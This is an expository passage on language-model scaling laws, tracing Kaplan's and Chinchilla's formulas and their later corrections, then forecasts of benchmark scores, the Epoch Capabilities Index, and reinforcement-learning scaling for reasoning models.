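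The writer Gwern Branwen drew the strongest conclusion in the same month, arguing in *The scaling hypothesis* (2020) that neural networks keep absorbing data and compute, and show new abilities as the problems get harder. According to the hypothesis, simple units and simple learning algorithms are enough for general intelligence if they get sufficiently varied experience at sufficient scale. Branwen also suggested a mechanism. A small network with little data relies on memorised fragments and superficial patterns, much like the shortcuts researchers had found in reading tests. If the data are hard and varied enough, those tricks stop working, and the network can only improve by learning something more general.

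This hypothesis goes well beyond a scaling law, because loss could keep falling as predicted while the network learned only more trivia and better style. *larger language models may disappoint you*, written by a sceptic, predicts roughly that outcome. In its forecast, bigger models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and will remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities. Results on hard mathematics, such as o4-mini's on FrontierMath, have since gone against this forecast. They aren't a clean test of the hypothesis, though, because developers had by then added reinforcement learning and let models use more compute on each answer.

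Other laboratories took up scaling quickly. In a later note, *scaling hypothesis revisited*, Branwen observed that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that loss was still following the same scaling curves. Most of these developers used the extra compute to make their models larger, in line with Kaplan's law. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but neither was trained on more than the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3.

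### The Chinchilla formula

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that these models were too large for their compute budgets. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 Transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained networks of several sizes at each. At a given budget, a very small network lacks capacity and a very large one sees too few tokens, so the loss is lowest at a size in between.

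As the compute budget C grew, the best network size grew as C^0.49 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.51. A hundred times more compute should therefore go into a network about ten times larger, trained on about ten times more text. The best ratio was roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3 and 1.1 for Gopher.

The team also fitted a single formula to all their results:

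L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even a perfect model of English cannot predict every next word with certainty, so some loss always remains. A/N^α is the loss added because the network is finite, and it shrinks as the network grows. B/D^β is the loss added because training uses a finite number of tokens.

To test the result, the team trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Gopher's N is 280 × 10⁹, so N^0.34 is about 7,800 and the size penalty is 406.4 / 7,800 = 0.052. Its D is 300 × 10⁹, so D^0.28 is about 1,635 and the data penalty is 410.7 / 1,635 = 0.251. The same steps for Chinchilla give the values in the second column.

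| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Ideal loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size penalty (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Making the network four times smaller raised the loss by 0.031, while training on more text lowered it by 0.088. Most of Gopher's loss above the ideal came from too little training text.

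Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost everything the team measured. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, and was ahead in 51 of the 57 subjects. Loss and test scores do not always improve together this consistently. Chinchilla is also cheaper to run because it is smaller. It used a slightly better training algorithm, however, and Hoffmann and colleagues had the resources for only these two runs at that scale. The comparison is therefore not perfectly clean, but a developer who had followed Kaplan's advice would still have built the worse model.

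### Why Kaplan's advice differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. This explanation was reasonable but turned out to be mostly wrong. Training software usually lowers this rate gradually, so that the last steps are small. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all their runs, long enough for about 130 billion tokens. If they judged a run much earlier than that, it was still taking large steps, and its loss was higher than it would have been on a schedule of the right length.

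Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then removed possible causes of the discrepancy one by one, over more than 900 training runs. They started with an exponent for network size of 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team found before adjusting it down to 0.73.

First they counted the operations in the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token. Kaplan's team had left these operations out, which understates compute by about 10% in larger networks and about 90% in the smallest. Including them lowered the exponent to 0.71.

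Next they shortened the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire ideal run for some small networks. Matching it to the size of the network brought the exponent to 0.60. Then they tried Hoffmann's explanation and gave every run its own schedule for lowering the learning rate, which only reduced the exponent to 0.57. Finally, they went back to a constant learning rate, but tuned the rate and the number of tokens per step for each network size. This brought the exponent to 0.50, in line with Chinchilla.

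Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to Kaplan's team studying small networks and leaving out the embedding parameters. When they simulated the Chinchilla study under those conditions, they got exponents close to Kaplan's. The two accounts overlap a good deal, since in both, Kaplan's team ignored a part of the network that matters a lot when the network is small and hardly at all when it is large, which tilted the fitted line. The tilt was too slight to notice in small networks, but it caused large errors when developers extended the line to models a hundred times larger.

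### The corrected constants

Hoffmann's formula also had a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 240 training runs from a chart in Hoffmann's paper by reading each point's position and colour. The published constants fitted these data badly. They implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the Hoffmann team's other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The reported range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

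There were two causes. The fitting software had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed this. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data penalty by about 13% when D is in the hundreds of billions.

The corrected formula is:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

It gives 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The ranking is the same, but the gap is about half as large as before. The new constants also agree much better with the way DeepMind built Chinchilla. At a fixed budget, making the network 1% larger means training on about 1% fewer tokens. The best split is the point where the two effects on the loss cancel, which happens when

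α × (size penalty) = β × (data penalty)

For Chinchilla, the published constants make the two sides of the equation 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that the model should have been even smaller and trained on more text. With the corrected constants, both sides are 0.028.

In Besiroglu and colleagues' version, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.157 above the ideal loss. Ten times more compute, divided well between model size and training data, would remove about a third of that gap, lowering the total loss from 1.97 to 1.92. That is a fall of less than 3%, whereas Kaplan's law predicts 11%. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it treats all of the loss as removable.

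Language models may still have had much room to improve in 2022, despite the small gap between their loss and the estimated floor. The floor is an extrapolation with a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of the remaining gap. More importantly, the formula doesn't identify which predictions make up that gap. If they are the ones that require following an argument or working out a sum, as the scaling hypothesis would suggest, a small fall in average loss could bring a large gain in ability.

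### Running short of text

Chinchilla's rule made text a scarce resource. Hoffmann estimated that a network with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. Developers also have a reason to train on more text than the rule prescribes, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to use. Researchers have studied networks trained on as many as 640 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which higher-quality text lowered the ideal number of tokens per parameter.

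The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times, but Hoffmann's team fitted their formula to runs that mostly saw each piece of text once. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that it cannot tell a trillion different tokens from a hundred billion tokens read ten times. It also leaves out overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data and gets worse on new text. Their replacement is:

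L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which is about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. T is the number of tokens the network processes, counting repeats, and D is now the number of unique tokens. When h is small and there are no repeats, the formula behaves much like Hoffmann's. The last term, which is new, grows with the size of the network, and only more unique data can reduce it. Repeating text lowers the second term but not the last. Any fixed dataset therefore has a best network size, beyond which larger networks do worse even with unlimited compute. In tests on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, networks began to do worse beyond about 250,000 parameters.

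To compare formulas, Bryant and Liu fitted each one to runs that used less compute and predicted the loss of the tenth that used the most. Hoffmann's formula was off by about 2% on the original Chinchilla runs, by 9% on a set of language models trained on repeated text, and by 17% on small networks trained on simple stories. The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons across different datasets, and the next-best formula's error was typically 1.5 times as large.

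Testing on held-out runs makes this fairly convincing, even though the new formula has eight adjustable constants to Hoffmann's five. The evidence for large language models is weaker, because Bryant and Liu's own experiments were small and they had only one public set of language-model runs with repeated text. Their results suggest that a shortage of text slows progress without stopping it, and that as text becomes more expensive, the best plan shifts towards a smaller collection and more passes over it. How far this can go in the largest models is still unknown.

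### Exponents without an agreed theory

Nobody can yet derive these exponents from first principles. Older theory predicted that error would fall as the amount of data grew, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 in most of their tests. Hoffmann and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect exponents near 0.5 for both size and data, but found 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. The correction raised the data exponent to 0.37, which is still well below 0.5.

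According to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), later theory rigorously explains why the curve is a power law, but not why it levels off. Physicists and computer scientists have since proposed more explanations. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025), for example, borrows a method from physics for relating a system's behaviour at different scales. Lavie, Levi and Kahn still describe scaling laws as an empirical finding in their review of the statistics of deep learning, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). They see a substantial gap between what theorists can prove about training and what works in practice.

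Even the form of the equation is unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula joins size and data. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula nearly halved the error of Hoffmann's formula within the range used for fitting. For runs far outside that range, which are the ones developers most want to predict, the improvement was only about 6%.

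Without a theory, the reason to extrapolate a scaling law is that it has held so far. Extrapolation has predicted the general trend well but the details poorly. Kaplan's law fitted its own data very well, yet it led developers to build models several times too large. The constants also apply only to a particular network design, kind of data and training method, so a developer who changes any of these has to run the small experiments again.

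## From lower loss to higher test scores, 2020 to 2026

Loss is an average over every token in a large sample of text, while a benchmark score depends only on the answers to a fixed set of questions. A language model that gets better at predicting recipes and football reports will have a lower loss but may be no better at algebra. Even when its algebra improves, its score can stay at chance for a long time and then climb quickly, because many scoring rules give no credit for nearly right answers. GPT-3's MMLU scores followed this pattern. They were still near chance at 13 billion parameters and 18 points higher in the full model.

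### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases like this one. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a chart, the score stays near chance until training compute reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance.

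One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. LaMDA, a family of models from Google, needed 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP. Some ways of using a model also had a threshold. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps, beat asking for the answer directly only once training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP.

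One SuperGLUE task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single solved example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. More scale had been enough, contrary to what the results from smaller models had suggested.

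These thresholds are rough. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower them. Developers also train only a few sizes of each model, often far apart in compute, so a score that rose gradually between two sizes would look like a jump on the chart.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, three researchers at Stanford University argued that most of these jumps come from the way people score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a model whose loss falls smoothly as it grows. Suppose the benchmark uses exact match and the right answer is L tokens long. If the model gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with a probability of about

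accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers work out as follows.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers wholly right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model's accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.70, it makes two fewer mistakes per ten-token answer, but its score hardly changes. A later rise from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one mistake per answer and raises the score from about 35% to about 90%. The formula assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the formula's curves look much like the published ones.

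They tested the idea on GPT-3 and its successors with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the models seemed to acquire these skills suddenly. When the researchers instead counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions. On the longer tests, even the smallest models scored above chance.

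Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that is the source of many claimed emergent abilities. More than 92% of the claims on BIG-Bench relied on either exact match or a rule that gives a point only if the model puts its highest probability on the right option. This is limited evidence because such rules are common everywhere, and exact match alone appears in about four-fifths of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. The stronger evidence is that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also made small image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score, in a field where they knew of no reports of emergence.

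### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they saw the loss on the correct answers improve among small models whose scores were still flat, which supports Schaeffer's account. But some of the jumps are on classification tasks, where the answers are too short for small errors to multiply. A developer who knows that the loss is improving also still can't tell at what model size the score will start to rise.

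Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used smoother scores in a direct test and got a different result from Schaeffer's. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, throughout training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only after the model's loss on ordinary text had dropped below a certain level. On these tests, the scoring rule alone does not explain the bend in the curve.

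Another objection to Schaeffer's argument is practical. Someone who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right, so exact match measures what the user cares about, and by that measure the model's usefulness does change quickly. Schaeffer's argument is strongest against the idea that something discontinuous happens inside the model. It is much less helpful for predicting which tasks the next model will be able to do, unless forecasters can find a smoother measure and know how scores on it relate to scores on the strict one.

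### Forecasts from training compute

OpenAI published such a forecast for GPT-4 in 2023, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each model, OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate across the problems. It then fitted a power law to these averages and extended it to GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report shows GPT-4's result close to the forecast but gives no average error. It also notes that larger models sometimes do worse on individual problems, even though the average improves smoothly.

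Taking the logarithm turns the exponent in Schaeffer's formula into a multiplier. If accuracy is p^L, then minus the logarithm of accuracy is L × (−ln p), the length of the answer times the loss per token. When the loss per token follows a power law, so does minus the logarithm of accuracy.

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, fitted a law of this form to a wider set of benchmarks:

−ln Q = A / C^α

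Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If α is 0.3, ten times more compute halves the left-hand side. A model with 1% accuracy would reach 10% with ten times the compute, and further tenfold increases would take it to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The gains start small, grow and then shrink, so the formula can follow an S-shaped curve with only two constants.

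The team ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. To test the law, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of word problems. A more flexible curve with extra constants had a slightly higher average error, 2.5 points.

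This is a good result, but the extrapolation was fairly short. The largest runs used roughly an eighth of GPT-3's compute, and OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 had extrapolated much further. Krajewski's team also fitted the law without any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such low scores were too noisy. The law therefore describes how a score rises once it is above chance, but it doesn't predict when the rise will begin, which is the question Wei and colleagues raised.

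Earlier in 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalyzed results on 46 tasks from a previous study, checking whether scores rose in a straight line once a simple formula had transformed the loss. The fit was close on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, the score was too noisy, showed no trend, got worse as models improved, changed direction, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

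The 39% is the share of tasks whose scores fit one family of curves. The other 61% are not all random. They can include tasks whose scores follow a clean S-curve, since Lourie and colleagues class that kind of sudden rise as hard to extrapolate. That classification is fair for a forecaster who only has results from the flat part of the curve.

One response to so many shapes is to train a neural network to forecast scores instead of choosing a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* with a small network, using 144 training runs of other models and their results on 66 tasks. The network takes a model's scores from the first fifth of training and predicts the rest. It also takes the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens of text, rather than the average loss, because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting quite different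 things.

The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula. The formula had an advantage in this comparison, because Hu's team gave it the model's true later loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. When comparing two set-ups, the network correctly predicted which would do better 76.6% of the time. But a developer has to pay for the first fifth of a training run before getting a forecast. The network learned from models with at most a billion parameters, and the largest model in the test had 12 billion, so there is no evidence yet on how it would do with the largest commercial models.

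### Why the forecasts disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the models share a training recipe. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula to twelve variants of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The formula predicts test scores from training compute and the amount of text in the prompt. On the models used for the fit, its average error was 1.0 point on arithmetic, 3.7 points on common-sense questions and 0.7 points on translation.

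They then tried the formula on models they had not used to fit it. Its predictions were never more than 3.1 points off for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which used about five times the compute of the 13-billion version. But it underestimated the score of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the common-sense questions by 26 points. Gemma's developers had used different data and methods, and their model scored much higher on that task for the compute it used. Hu and colleagues found the same problem with the S-shaped formula, whose errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar ones.

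Krajewski's team avoided this problem by training all their models themselves in much the same way. Their low error shows that scores can be predictable for a developer who keeps to one training recipe. It doesn't show that an outsider could predict the scores of another company's next model, or even that the developer's own law would still hold if the training data changed.

The choice of tasks matters too. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks on which their models scored clearly above chance. Lourie and colleagues took their 46 tasks from a broad collection that included parts of BIG-Bench. Small details of the test can also change the shape of the curve. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that tested models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. As the loss fell, scores rose steadily in one study but went up and down in the other, which had given the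 models fewer answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models' losses were too similar to show one.

The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text by their scores on CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions. At the same loss, models trained on one collection scored higher than the others when the researchers measured loss on web text, but lower when they measured it on computer code.

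The remaining differences in scores come from what developers do after the main training run. Most models go through post-training, which includes practice at following instructions and reinforcement learning, so two models built from the same base can end up with very different scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the score that developers can attain with a given amount of compute, instead of the average score. They gathered results for about 7,000 models and fitted an S-curve so that, at any level of compute, 98% of models should score below it.

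| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | hard BIG-Bench tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 56% |
| MATH, level 5 | the hardest contest problems in the set | 54% |
| MUSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% |

To test whether these limits hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models repeatedly scored above the old limit without using more compute in the main training run. The limit on instruction-following also rose, but by less.

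Models that had completed only the main training run already scored close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, but well below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A forecast based on training compute alone should therefore work better for tests of knowledge than for tests of skills that developers add later. The stability is less impressive because most of these periods lasted only three months. The coverage figure reflects only how many models beat the limit, so a few could have beaten it by a lot.

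### Scores that rise together

General improvement is easier to predict than the score on any one test, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) measured how closely scores move together, using results for 77 openly available models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability.

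They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then a second that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component, which was close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%. If the benchmarks had measured unrelated skills, no single component could have explained so much of the variation.

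Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The lines differed between families because some turned compute into higher scores more efficiently than others. This explains how Montgomery's formula could work well on Llama and fail on Gemma, even though scores in both families improve with compute.

Ruan and colleagues also plotted scores on some of the supposedly emergent tasks against these components instead of compute. With dozens of models to fill in the gaps, the jumps became smooth S-curves, and they could predict the upper part of a curve from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They could also predict how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions, using only simple test scores and models weaker than GPT-3.5.

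A shared component does not prove that models have one underlying ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading scores rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, across models that range from tiny to very large, scores on any tests that improve with scale will rise together. The claim that more compute brings gains across many benchmarks hardly depends on the explanation, because the scores did rise together, and within each model family they rose with compute. The main limit on this evidence is that all the benchmarks are text-based and most are question-and-answer tests.

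### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time, after they stop scoring near zero and before they score near the maximum. To avoid this limit, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combine many benchmarks into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version.

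The method gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. (C is no longer training compute here.) It predicts the model's score as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score changes on either side, and it is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. Software tries different values of all these numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

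On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. Going from 150 to 160 adds only ten points, to 98%, although the ECI gain is the same.

Benchmarks that tested different models can still be connected if enough models have scores on more than one benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The mock AIME therefore helps connect GSM8K, which GPT-4 had nearly solved, with FrontierMath, which was still hard for GPT-5.

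The formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Points have meaning only within this scale, and a model with an ECI of 150 is not 15% better than one with an ECI of 130 in any useful sense. The formula also contains no dates or training compute figures, so a steady trend in the results is a finding rather than a product of the method.

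Ho's team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. As an outside check, they compared capability with the length of task that models can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The two matched well (R² = 0.85), and better than most single benchmarks did, though any two measures that rise year after year will match to some extent.

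Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. A single score summarises a model fairly well, but it hides differences that could matter a great deal to a buyer. The scale is least reliable at the top, because few models have scored high on the newest benchmarks and the method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

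### The trend since 2023

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 167 |

These values come from different editions of the index, and they change a little when Epoch AI adds new results. The value for o1 was about 141 in an earlier edition. Each value has a margin of error, and the range for Gemini 3 Pro was 151.5 to 158.4. A lead of a point or two between rival models therefore means very little, but the rise of about 41 points since GPT-4 is far larger than these uncertainties.

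Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. It has since risen by about 15 points a year, which implies roughly 8 points a year before. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without this training have improved by only 6.

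That comparison probably overstates the effect of reasoning itself, because developers have also moved their best people and most of their effort to reasoning models. Reasoning training also helps most with mathematics and programming, so an index with many hard tests in those subjects may speed up more than one built on general knowledge. But Epoch AI finds a similar change in a separate measure, the length of tasks models can complete, which began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

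The faster rate has continued. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists the model at 167, the highest value so far. That is 17 points above GPT-5, released thirteen months earlier, so the frontier rose by about 16 points a year.

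## Reasoning models and computing power spent on each answer, 2024 to 2026

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 cover the compute used in a model's main training run. Reasoning models also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and for inference, when the trained model produces its answers. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that scores rise steadily as either of these increases.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

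Most companies have published little about how they train reasoning models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe one version in detail. They take a language model that has finished its main training run and first train it to imitate worked solutions. Then they repeat this loop thousands of times:

1. Software picks 48 problems from a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems.
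2. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each problem. An attempt consists of up to 12,288 tokens of working, followed by a short solution. If the working runs too long, the software inserts a sentence announcing that time is up.
3. A checking program ignores the working and compares the final answer with the known one. A right answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1.
4. The software subtracts the average reward for that problem from the reward of each attempt.
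5. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right. The average reward is (4 − 12)/16 = −0.5, and subtracting it from each reward gives +1.5 for a right attempt and −0.5 for a wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues therefore leave such problems out of the calculation, and permanently drop any problem the model solves at least 90% of the time.

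Training strengthens whatever kinds of reasoning tend to come before right answers, without anyone grading the reasoning itself. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1, the company's first reasoning model, to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when one was failing.

Writing out long working helps partly because a network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, about two operations for each parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters does about 1.6 × 10¹² operations to write a 100-token answer, but about 2 × 10¹⁴ if it writes out its working first and uses all 12,288 tokens. It can also use the intermediate results it has written, like a person doing a long sum on paper.

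The method needs an automatic checker. Software can compare numbers or run a program against tests, but it marks essays much less reliably. The results for o1-preview, an early version of o1, are consistent with this limit. In blind comparisons, OpenAI's human raters preferred o1-preview to the older GPT-4o by a large margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

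### What o1 showed

OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, the American school mathematics contest, which has 15 problems.

| System | How it answered | Problems solved | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | one attempt | 1.8 | 12% |
| o1 | one attempt | 11.1 | 74% |
| o1 | most common answer of 64 attempts | 12.5 | 83% |
| o1 | best of 1,000 attempts, as ranked by a trained scorer | 13.9 | 93% |

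Most of the gain came from the new training and the long reasoning before each answer. Making 64 attempts at each problem added another 9 points but used 64 times the inference compute.

OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against training compute and one against inference compute. In both, accuracy rose smoothly on a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by the same factor. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the training axis must show only reinforcement learning compute, because if it showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to build many versions of o1 on unfinished main training runs.

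The improvement was much smaller on tests of knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 scored 77.3% against GPT-4o's 50.6%, and became the first model to beat the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited to answer the same questions. On MMLU, o1 scored 90.8% against GPT-4o's 88.0%, although there was also less room to improve.

Developers then increased RL compute very quickly. Khatri and colleagues put the increase from o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold. They also calculate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on RL for its R1-Zero model as on the main training run. A tenfold increase from that level would still leave RL using less than half as much compute as the main run. A hundredfold increase would bring it to nearly four times as much, so growth at this pace cannot last long unless total training budgets grow as well.

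### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted a scaling law for RL. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip, and fitted this formula to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate of attempts at held-out problems, R₀ is the starting rate, and C is RL compute. A is the ceiling that R approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

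A hypothetical model might start at 35%, with a ceiling of 65%, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It would reach 41% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 4,000, 59% after 16,000 and 63% after 64,000. The last two fourfold increases add 9 points and then 4, and more RL would never take the model past 65%.

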